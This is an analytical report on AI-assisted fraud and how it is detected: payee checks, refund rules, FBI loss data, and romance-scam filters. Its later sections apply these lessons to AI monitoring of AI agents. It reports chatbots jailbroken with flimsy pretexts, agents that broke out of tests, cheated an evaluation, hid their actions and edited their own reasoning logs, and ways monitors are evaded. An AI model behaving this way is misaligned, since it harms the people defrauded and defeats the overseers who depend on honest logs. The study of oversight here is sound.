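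Payee checks help explain the difference. Britain's Confirmation of Payee system compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. When the clerk types the supplier's name but the account belongs to someone else, the bank warns her. The victim of a fake investment company types the company's name and gets a match, because the account is in that name. UK Finance adds that people who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings, and that these scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual.

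The redirection scams include the frauds that BEC leads to. Losses from fake invoices and changed bank details fell to £41.3 million in 2025, and losses from messages impersonating a chief executive were only £5.6 million. Payee checks are useful here because a language model can't change the name on a bank account, though it can invent a plausible reason for the mismatch, such as a recent merger. The checks can't explain the whole decline, because the largest banks began introducing them in 2020, covering around 90% of transactions in the main payment systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

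### Delays and refunds

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the financial regulator, the FCA. The delay gives staff time to talk to the customer, and some banks now have specialist teams for what they call "breaking the spell".

The FCA proposed to judge the policy by counting how many delayed payments banks later completed and how many they identified as fraudulent. These counts would give only a rough precision for delays, because a victim who still believes the scammer may insist on paying, and the payment would then look like a false alarm. The Treasury doesn't collect data on the policy, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Payments*, so it is hard to say how much money delays have saved.

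The evidence on refunds is much better. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims who were tricked into authorising a payment, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This gives both banks a financial reason to detect scams. The Payment Systems Regulator hired Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the first year. The consultancy found that losses on Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred.

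The rules covered every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and relied partly on the pattern of the reductions. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. That fits the theory that firms acted because they faced large bills. But unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, and some of these firms might have improved their weak controls without the rules.

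UK Finance, by contrast, recorded a 19% rise in authorised losses in 2025. The two figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims in UK Finance's 2025 total probably began before the refund rules. Frontier Economics compared only losses reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) fairly objected that this leaves out many romance and investment scams, since investment scams alone made up 38% of authorised losses in 2025. The fall is probably real for scams that victims discover quickly, but it is not yet known whether losses also fell for those that take longer to discover.

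Some criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused that whole increase, they would save only about £34 million a year net, less than the £44–56 million that Frontier Economics estimates they cost banks in extra prevention and administration. That is close to a worst case, and fraud might well have grown without the rules. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

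Fraud controls also burden honest customers. Payment Expert's *UK banks blocking crypto payments* (2026) reports a cryptocurrency trade group's claim that British banks now block or delay about 40% of all crypto transactions, though the group has an obvious interest in that figure. Frontier Economics found that banks had added friction mainly to riskier payments, including crypto, and found little evidence of wider harm.

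### A week of friendly messages

Romance-baiting scams are especially hard to detect. The scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models. Models have become cheaper since then, so cost is probably less of an obstacle now.

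The researchers also tested whether a language model could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted two partners, one human and one an AI agent, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the humans 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI significantly more.

The study had so few volunteers that the gap in compliance is only about six people, which could be chance, depending on how many volunteers said yes to both partners. The two partners also recommended different apps. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, and they had less practice and less reason to succeed than real scammers. The study paid volunteers to keep chatting, whereas a real target can stop replying. The result is still worrying because the agent used 2025 models and chatted for a week while raising hardly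 any lasting suspicion.

Gressel and colleagues then tested three safety filters on invented conversations, 250 of each type. The filters judged each message separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if any of its messages triggered a filter.

| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
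| Romance-baiting, over seven days | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers checked the flagged romance conversations and found that every flag was a mistake. In one conversation, the filter had misclassified affectionate teasing as harassment. The true detection rate was therefore zero for all three.

These results are weaker evidence against filters in general than they seem. The OpenAI and Google tools screen for abuse and other harmful speech, and they missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard is the fairer test, since it caught nearly all the direct scams but none of the slow-building ones. The romance conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter that judged single messages had almost nothing to detect.

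Judging each message separately also makes a false alarm more likely as a conversation gets longer. The romance conversations had 30 to 50 turns a day, or roughly 280 in a week. If OpenAI's false alarms were independent, a rate of about 1 in 1,300 messages would be enough to flag 18.8% of the conversations.

### Why the sequence matters

Suppose a stranger makes contact by mistake, suggests moving to a private app, writes every day, mentions a successful investment and then recommends a trading platform. Each step also happens in genuine friendships. If each is three times as likely in a scam, none of them justifies a warning by itself. If the steps are also independent, all five together multiply the odds of a scam by 3⁵, or 243. If one conversation in 10,000 is a scam to begin with, the odds rise to about 1 to 41.

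The real increase would be smaller, because friends who write every day are also more likely to discuss money. But a detector that judges each message separately can't combine the evidence. Gressel and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to finance, but they didn't build or test a detector that does this.

### Calls and texts

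Phone scams are more common than email scams in Britain and cost consumers more. In UK Finance's data for 2025, victims traced 17% of authorised scams and 28% of the losses to telecommunications, compared with 1% and 7% for email. These shares are imprecise because victims don't always know where a scam began, but the gap is large.

Some phones can now analyse a call as it happens and warn their owner. Blunt scams are probably easy to recognise from their wording. The tax scams that Llama Guard caught relied on threats and urgency, as many scam calls do. But those were text conversations generated by a single model, with no accents, background noise or transcription errors, so the 97.6% is at best an optimistic estimate for real calls.

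Even a low false-positive rate would annoy phone users. Llama Guard flagged 1 of the 250 ordinary chats. At that rate, someone with five calls a day would get about seven false warnings a year, which may be more than the scam calls they answer. The warning also has to come before the victim pays, so the detector must judge the call from only part of the conversation.

Banks can get some help detecting fraud without listening to customers' calls. UK Finance describes a scheme called Scams Signal, in which mobile networks send banks information in real time. A bank might learn that a customer is on a long call while making an unusual transfer. UK Finance gives no detection or false-positive rate for the scheme.

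### The cost of reading whole conversations

A detector that follows a conversation for weeks needs access to the messages, or at least a running summary of them. Most of what it reads will be innocent and some of it will be intimate. The other person in the conversation may never have agreed to the monitoring. Romance scammers also move promising targets to encrypted apps, whose operators can't read the messages.

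The detector could run on the victim's phone and show its warnings only to the victim. That protects privacy much better than sending the text to a company, but it leaves the victim to decide whether to act on the warnings, and the victim may already trust the scammer more than the detector. If the phone alerted a bank or a relative instead, every false alarm would expose part of a private relationship.

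If one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate raises about 11 false warnings for each correct one. Checking the same conversation every day adds more false warnings. If the mistakes were independent, a 0.1% rate per check would wrongly flag nearly 6% of genuine conversations within 60 days. The real figure would probably be lower, because repeated verdicts on one conversation are unlikely to be independent. But a false warning that someone's new partner is a criminal does more harm than a newsletter wrongly sent to spam.

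Banks can look for a sequence in the payments instead. British romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments in 2025, of about £640 each. With the invented £50 cost of a wrong refusal, a bank that judges a £640 payment alone should refuse it if the probability of fraud is above about 7%. If the bank expects the other eight or nine payments to follow, the total loss would be about £6,200, and the threshold drops to 0.8%. But more than 99% of payments just above that threshold would be genuine, so phoning the customer makes more sense than refusing the payment.

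## Checking the verdict against reported losses

If email filters and payment checks were falling behind, losses from email fraud should be growing faster than inflation, and the growth should have sped up after 2023 as criminals started using language models. If filters had stopped making much difference, email fraud should also have grown about as fast as scams that reach people by phone or social media.

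The best public record for checking this comes from complaints victims file with IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Business email compromise is the most useful category, because a loss usually means a message reached someone, convinced them and led to a payment that the bank let through. The FBI's definition also covers fraud through hijacked accounts, phone calls and virtual meetings, so a filter could not have stopped some of these cases.

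### Business email compromise since 2022

The figures below come from the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The inflation adjustment uses the annual averages in the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *U.S. Consumer Price Index*, a table of federal data.

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | BEC losses in 2025 dollars | All reported losses in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
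| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74bn | $3.02bn | $11.3bn |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95bn | $3.11bn | $13.2bn |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77bn | $2.84bn | $17.0bn |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05bn | $3.05bn | $20.9bn |

Adjusted for inflation, losses from business email compromise (BEC) were only 1% higher in 2025 than in 2022, while total reported losses rose by 84%. BEC's share of the total fell from 27% to 15%.

The 2025 figures are less reassuring. BEC complaints rose by 16% and losses by 10%, or 7% after inflation. The average loss per complaint fell to about $123,000, 7% less than in 2024 after inflation. We would expect more victims and smaller losses per victim if cheaper lures had made smaller companies worth attacking. The change could also mean that more small companies had heard of IC3, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

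Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion, but most of the growth since 2022 came from other kinds of fraud. In 2025 dollars:

| Type of fraud | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | $265m | $798m | +202% |
| Tech support | $887m | $2,135m | +141% |
| Investment | $3,643m | $8,649m | +137% |
| Romance and similar | $810m | $929m | +15% |
| BEC | $3,017m | $3,047m | +1% |
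| Card and cheque fraud | $291m | $283m | −3% |

Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses. The scammers typically make contact through texts, social media, advertisements or dating apps, so their messages never pass through a company's email filter. The two types of fraud with the least growth are the ones that filters or banks' card-fraud detectors have the best chance of stopping. That is consistent with the detectors working, though these frauds differ in many other ways too.

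The FBI's separate phishing category is no help here. Its losses were $160 million in 2022, $19 million in 2023, $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025, while complaints fell by 40%. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so if a phishing email leads to a fraudulent invoice, the loss may appear under business email compromise (BEC).

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's first figures on AI, in the 2025 report, show 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, and just 135 BEC complaints accounted for $30 million.

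A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. This misses every victim who didn't notice AI or didn't think to mention it. It can also include cases where the criminal used no AI, such as a fake investment platform that advertised an "AI trading system". The FBI notes that total investment losses were far higher than the $632 million, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most of those scammers had used no AI.

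The AI table's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. It adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves roughly $95 million in losses unassigned. On the published figures, AI-related complaints account for 1% of BEC losses, and they would account for only about 4% even if all the unassigned losses were BEC.

Hao and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that at least 14% of the BEC emails in their April 2025 data were AI-written. Both figures can be right, because the study measured the wording of emails that a filter had caught, whereas the FBI adds up the money lost in successful frauds that victims connected with AI. Victims have less reason to suspect AI in a well-written email than in a cloned voice on the phone.

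If AI-written emails had caused 14% of BEC losses, those losses would have been about $427 million, 14 times the FBI's figure. Victims would have mentioned AI in cases making up only one-fourteenth of that amount. But the gap could also exist because AI-written emails are less profitable than human-written ones, or because filters catch more of them. The 1% is therefore not evidence that AI plays a small part in BEC, and the $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses due to AI.

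### Why BEC losses have grown so little

Effective filters are one explanation for the steady losses. Microsoft detected 3.4 million BEC emails in May 2026 and 3.9 million in June, in line with its monthly figures over the previous year. If attackers sent a steady number, steady losses would mean that defences had stayed effective. But Microsoft's count would also have stayed flat if attackers had sent more and all the extra emails had got through.

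Banks may deserve some of the credit. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon was tricked into wiring more than $6 million to an account whose owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send money on to Hong Kong. The FBI had already had the account frozen in March, after a home buyer in Missouri sent it $1.3 million. The receiving bank recognised the problem and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money, and the quality of the email made no difference at that point. Payee checks seem to have helped against invoice fraud in Britain, but the FBI publishes no count of BEC payments that American banks refused, so its data can't separate the effect of banks from that of filters.

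Recovered money has little effect on the growth in reported losses. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. The year before, it froze $562 million out of $848 million, or 66%. The FBI describes freezing part of victims' "reported losses", which suggests that frozen money stays in the totals. Even if the FBI does subtract it, adding back every frozen dollar, as if all the cases had been BEC, would raise the growth in BEC losses in 2025 only from 10% to 12%.

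Under-reporting could hide much more. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) sets that estimate beside the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a different total for reported scams, $15.9 billion, and cites estimates upwards of $500 billion a year. These multiples, about 7 and more than 30, are too far apart to use for correcting the BEC figures. For the trend, though, the size of the gap matters less than whether it has changed:

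reported losses = actual losses × share reported

If victims reported 20% of BEC losses in 2022 and 10% in 2025, actual losses would have doubled while reported losses stayed flat. A halving of the reporting rate seems unlikely without some obvious cause, but a change of 10% or 20% could easily go unnoticed and would still be larger than the trend in the table. Reporting can also change abruptly. The FBI counted 102,692 complaints from the United Kingdom in 2024 and 4,106 in 2025. A change in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI records them, is a far better explanation than a 96% drop in British cybercrime.

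Slow adoption of AI may be the simplest explanation. Suppose a share *s* of BEC emails is AI-written, each of these earns *m* times as much on average as a human-written one, and attackers send the same number of emails as before. Losses then rise by

*s* × (*m* − 1)

With *s* at 14% and *m* at 2, losses rise by 14%. So even if AI made each email it wrote twice as profitable, total losses would rise by little more than they change in an ordinary year. After inflation, BEC losses rose by 3% in 2023, fell by 9% in 2024 and rose by 7% in 2025. The FBI's figures are good evidence that defences against BEC had not collapsed by the end of 2025, but it would take several more years of data to detect a gradual decline.

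### Whether attackers have moved to other channels

Filters could also hold BEC losses down by pushing criminals into other kinds of fraud, in which case the public would be no safer. That doesn't seem to explain the fast growth of investment fraud, because different people seem to be responsible for it. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. The BEC gang that the security company Fortra considers dominant works from Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. Microsoft's steady BEC counts don't suggest that BEC gangs are giving up on email either.

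There is better evidence that attackers are adding channels. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry association called the Anti-Phishing Working Group, cites one member's finding that phishing by text message rose 40% and phishing by phone call 20% from the first quarter to the second. Microsoft found that malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026, but that is still only about 10,000 attempts a week. Most of these callers pose as technical support, and hardly any pose as executives or ask about payments, so the calls aren't simply BEC carried out through Teams.

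Phishing on the web is growing too, but unevenly. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first. All of the increase came in June, since April and May were about level with the first quarter's monthly average. APWG counts each distinct phishing site reported to it as one attack, however many emails link to it, so the total excludes plain-text BEC emails, which link to no site.

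APWG's count also depends on email filters. Some mail systems stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG because they treat the forwarded copy as dangerous, so better filtering can make phishing look rarer. APWG's count of email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951. APWG counts distinct subject lines, which a language model can easily vary, so the count could rise without any increase in the number of emails.

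In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a login code from Microsoft and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page. Once the victim completes the usual security checks, the attacker gets access to the account. Filters have no fake login page to find, though some attacks use other phishing pages. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, by the security company Huntress, reports the most dramatic figure, a 1,380% rise in these attacks between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The figure covers all the device-code phishing Huntress saw, including attacks that didn't use the EvilTokens kit. The first period is two months longer than the second, so if Huntress compared raw counts, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold.

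A second company, Push Security, found a 37.5-fold increase in web pages used for device-code phishing, according to ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026). The growth is therefore probably real, but it started from a small base. In its review of the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft described the technique as an early sign, not yet on the scale of the other trends it was tracking. Huntress counted 344 victim organisations in one wave. For comparison, one BEC campaign that Microsoft observed on 1 June reached more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That campaign used an ordinary script to fill in names and addresses, and Microsoft doesn't mention AI.

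Huntress found no two identical lures among the 344 organisations. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports this as a sign that the attackers used generative AI to personalise messages at scale. That is plausible, particularly since EvilTokens has built-in AI features, but the growth could have other causes. Ready-made kits let people with little technical skill steal accounts, and the method gets around the extra login checks that stop someone with only a stolen password.

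Device-code phishing may eventually raise BEC losses instead of replacing them. Huntress describes attackers using AI to search stolen inboxes for conversations about wire transfers, which they can then reply to from the real account. Nearly all of the growth in device-code phishing came in 2026, after the period that the FBI's loss figures cover.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation would leave different traces, and most of the necessary records already exist somewhere:

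| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters work | Delivered BEC found later by people, per 1,000 users | Steady or falling, while attempts rise |
| Banks stop the payments | BEC payments attempted, refused and completed | A growing share refused |
| Recovery | Losses before and after freezing, for BEC alone | A growing gap between the two |
| Victims report less | A yearly survey of the same kinds of company | A falling share that told the FBI |
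| Attackers change channel | The first point of contact in every complaint | Less email and more calls or chat |
| Slow adoption of AI | AI-written share of the emails behind actual losses | A low share, with losses rising as it grows |

Banks' reports of suspected fraud could help with the second and fourth rows, because a bank can file one even when a victim is too embarrassed to tell anyone. But these reports also have gaps. Amir (2026), in *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports*, gives a Treasury figure of $12.7 billion tied to cryptocurrency scam centres since 2023. Victims reported $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI in 2025 alone.

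The test for AI adoption may be the easiest to run. The FBI already tells victims to keep the original emails. If it asked BEC victims to upload the first one, researchers could apply Hao and colleagues' method to emails that had cost someone money. If about 14% of 2,000 such emails were AI-written, the sampling error would be under two percentage points either way, although mistakes in recognising AI writing would add to that. If the AI-written share were much higher among successful frauds than among emails that filters had caught in the same months, AI-written emails would be getting past filters more often, fooling more people, or both.

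## What this contest suggests about AI systems that oversee other AI systems

AI companies run detectors on their own services, partly to stop criminals from using those services to write lures. Filters check each request before it reaches the model, the model's training should make it refuse harmful requests, and more filters check the answer before the user gets it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, describes these layers in Reuters' September 2025 special report *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

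The companies also use AI to watch AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. An agent could itself do something harmful, with or without a criminal's help. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and AI oversight means using AI systems to catch and stop the harm that could result. Determined opponents have been trying to evade fraud detectors for decades, so the detectors' record gives some idea of how AI oversight might go.

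### Asking chatbots for lures

Reuters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) for phishing emails aimed at older people. Grok wrote one on request. The others mostly refused requests that were obviously fraudulent, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a flimsy pretext. The chatbots were also inconsistent. For example, Grok refused one request as unethical and illegal, then complied with it a few minutes later in a new chat.

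The reporters picked nine of the several dozen emails they had collected and, with Heiding, tested them on 108 older volunteers. About 11%, or roughly 12 people, clicked. That is about twice the 5.8% that Proofpoint found in simulated phishing of its clients' employees, but the recipients were different, and the reporters had chosen the emails that looked most likely to work. The test shows that mainstream chatbots would write usable phishing emails in 2025. Because the reporters sent no human-written emails for comparison, it doesn't show that the chatbots' emails work better than those criminals write themselves.

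Models have changed since then, but refusals remain imperfect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. At that rate, if refusals were independent, someone who made ten such requests would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks that each looked like ordinary web development.

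### What the companies caught

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT in apparent attempts at fraud. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the company later banned a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It may have contacted hundreds of people, but OpenAI doesn't know how much they lost.

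The largest fraud case in Anthropic's report involved a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought all their matches were human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, which reassured anyone who had become suspicious.

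We can't tell from these reports how much misuse the companies miss. The reports describe selected cases, and Anthropic says its cases aren't typical. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it includes only banned accounts with enough detail to study. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of malicious accounts that Anthropic didn't ban.

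Bans don't always last, either. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. The platform also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), other attackers use different models at different stages of their work.

A criminal can avoid the companies' filters by running a model on his own computer. Mali's intelligence service did this with a surveillance platform that a consultant had built with Claude's help. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished product used local models and kept working. The Braunschweig trial had already shown that models on a researcher's own machines could write tailored phishing lures that 10% of recipients clicked. Better screening at OpenAI and Anthropic will make some criminals' work slower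 and more expensive, but email filters and banks still have to deal with the lures that criminals write elsewhere.

### What screening costs the honest user

The best published figures on false alarms come from classifiers that stop Claude from helping with weapons such as dangerous pathogens. They do the same kind of screening as fraud detectors, though they weren't built for fraud. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% and needed a fortieth of the computation of the baseline it was compared with, largely because it works as a cascade.

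A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, or 500 times the false-positive rate Cidon and colleagues wanted for business email. A chatbot can tolerate more false alarms because a refusal is immediate and visible. An honest user can rephrase the question, whereas someone whose invoice was quarantined may not find out for a week. But an attacker learns just as quickly that a request has failed.

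### Tests, tries and feedback

Fixed tests probably overstate how well oversight works, as they do with email. A list of openly malicious requests leaves out the user who splits the job into smaller parts, so even a fairly good result, such as nine refusals out of ten, doesn't measure how the system handles that user. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, similarly argues in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, that the safety tests AI companies publish may not represent how the companies use their models internally, with some safeguards off.

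A phishing email is the same in a test as in a real inbox, but a model under oversight may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its own risk assessment, the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes.

Feedback also helps people who attack AI safeguards. Anthropic describes a rival AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning and sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. In another case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it.

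Training could give a misaligned model the same kind of feedback that a phishing attacker gets from a test mailbox. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of learning to stop the behaviour.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Serious misbehaviour by AI agents is rare so far, which makes it hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

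Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. The fourth was in another set of internet-connected tests that Anthropic had overlooked. It discovered that incident only while putting together transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If there were no others, the rate was about 1 in 120 million transcripts.

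Suppose that the reviewing model wrongly flags 1 harmless transcript in 1,000 (an invented rate), and that a person needs five minutes to check each alert. The initial scan then makes an enormous difference:

| | Model reviews every transcript | Model reviews only flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts reviewed | 481 million | 9.2 million |
| Real incidents | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms | 481,000 | 9,200 |
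| Time for people to check them | 40,000 hours | 770 hours |
| False-positive rate at which one alert in ten is real | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 260,000 |

The model's review also costs less. If a transcript averages 20,000 tokens, also an invented figure, reading all of them at Claude Opus 5.5's public price of $4 per million tokens would cost about $38 million, while reading only the flagged ones would cost about $740,000.

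The initial scan saves so much work because it checks whether the model could have reached anything outside the test, which is much simpler than judging whether it meant harm. As is usual in a cascade, though, cases the first stage misses never reach the second. An agent that quietly put a flaw into its employer's software without using the internet would be one such case.

Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would find others. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

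Live monitoring is harder than this search because the monitor has to judge an action before the damage is done. If an agent takes 100 actions in a session and the monitor judges each separately, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per action would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless sessions, assuming independent errors.

### Evidence outside the conversation

The dating-app case shows that a monitor can learn little from text alone. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. The accounts were easier to recognise because most used proxy networks that Anthropic already tracks, and the studio had registered them under a series of throwaway organisations. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology, where the same question can come from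 a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. It now thinks that safe access requires both classifiers and evidence about who the user is and where they work.

For an AI agent, the equivalent evidence is the credentials it used, the computers it contacted and the files it changed. The transcripts of the four hacking incidents could have looked like a harmless exercise because the instructions described a simulation. A connection to a real company's server would have been much harder to misread. Blocking all outside connections would have prevented the break-ins regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

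Records kept by a separate system are also harder for an agent to alter. According to Gioino, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said the agents had tried to hide what they had done and modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. A phisher can write a misleading email but usually can't edit the mail server's log of where it came from. Whether an agent can edit the logs of its own actions depends on the permissions its developer gives it.

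### What developers can do that email filters can't

An AI developer can retrain its model, and sometimes does so quickly, while an email filter's operator has no such control over criminals. After Reuters told Google that Gemini had helped to write a test scam, Google said it had retrained the chatbot.

Developers can also read a model's reasoning, whereas a spam filter has no access to a spammer's thoughts. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including some where the user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. It carried on in character anyway, so its training had failed, but a monitor that read the reasoning could have raised an alarm. Such monitoring depends on the reasoning being an accurate record, and Manning's account of the Hugging Face agents is a reason not to assume that it is.

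A misaligned model may also get very few tries. A phisher loses almost nothing when an email is blocked, but one failed attempt by an agent to steal data or disable a monitor could lead its developer to investigate, retrain it or shut it down. A monitor that catches 98% of attempts would then be far more effective than an email filter with the same detection rate. However, developers run millions of copies of a model, and each copy can make its own attempt. The copies don't normally share what they learn, but Gioino reports that the OpenAI agents had passed notes to one another for months before the break-in. The monitor also loses its advantage if nobody notices the failed attempts.

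Other differences favour the model being watched. When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, the two may share blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both. If the monitors have the same blind spots, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. The problem is worse when a model watches a copy of itself, because the watcher will probably agree with the copy about what is harmless. An email attacker would have a similar advantage if he had the filter on his own machine. Using a model from another developer should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some weaknesses.

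The cost of a miss matters even more. The average BEC complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $123,000, so a company or an insurer can survive a few misses and learn from them. If a monitor missed a misaligned agent that did $10 billion of damage (an invented figure), that one miss would cost more than three years of reported BEC losses. A 99% detection rate would not help much if the remaining 1% included that case. A potential loss that large justifies investigating alarms that are very probably false, just as a bank has good reason to check a large payment even when fraud is unlikely. But it also means that developers can't wait for losses to find out whether their monitoring works.

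### When the watcher is weaker

Attackers and defenders in email can buy much the same models, but an AI system under oversight may be its developer's most capable model, in which case the overseer has to be a weaker model or another copy of the same one.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters by treating oversight as a contest between two players with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Under that system, the weaker player's chance of winning is

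1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. At a gap of 400 points the weaker player wins about 9% of the time. A model's skill at oversight need not rise in step with its general ability, so the researchers had models of different strengths play four games and estimated the relationship for each one.

They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which checks the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, where models argue for opposing answers, and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding hidden culprits. It was 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the overseer looks for a flaw planted in a program, and 9.4% in a war game. The chances were lower for wider gaps.

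These games test only skill, but a real overseer can also deny the stronger model access to the internet, so the games may make oversight look harder than it is. The variation between them is still informative, because it shows that a developer can't assume a monitor good at judging arguments will also be good at finding sabotage in code. This matters because many agents spend their time writing code.

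### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and because severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

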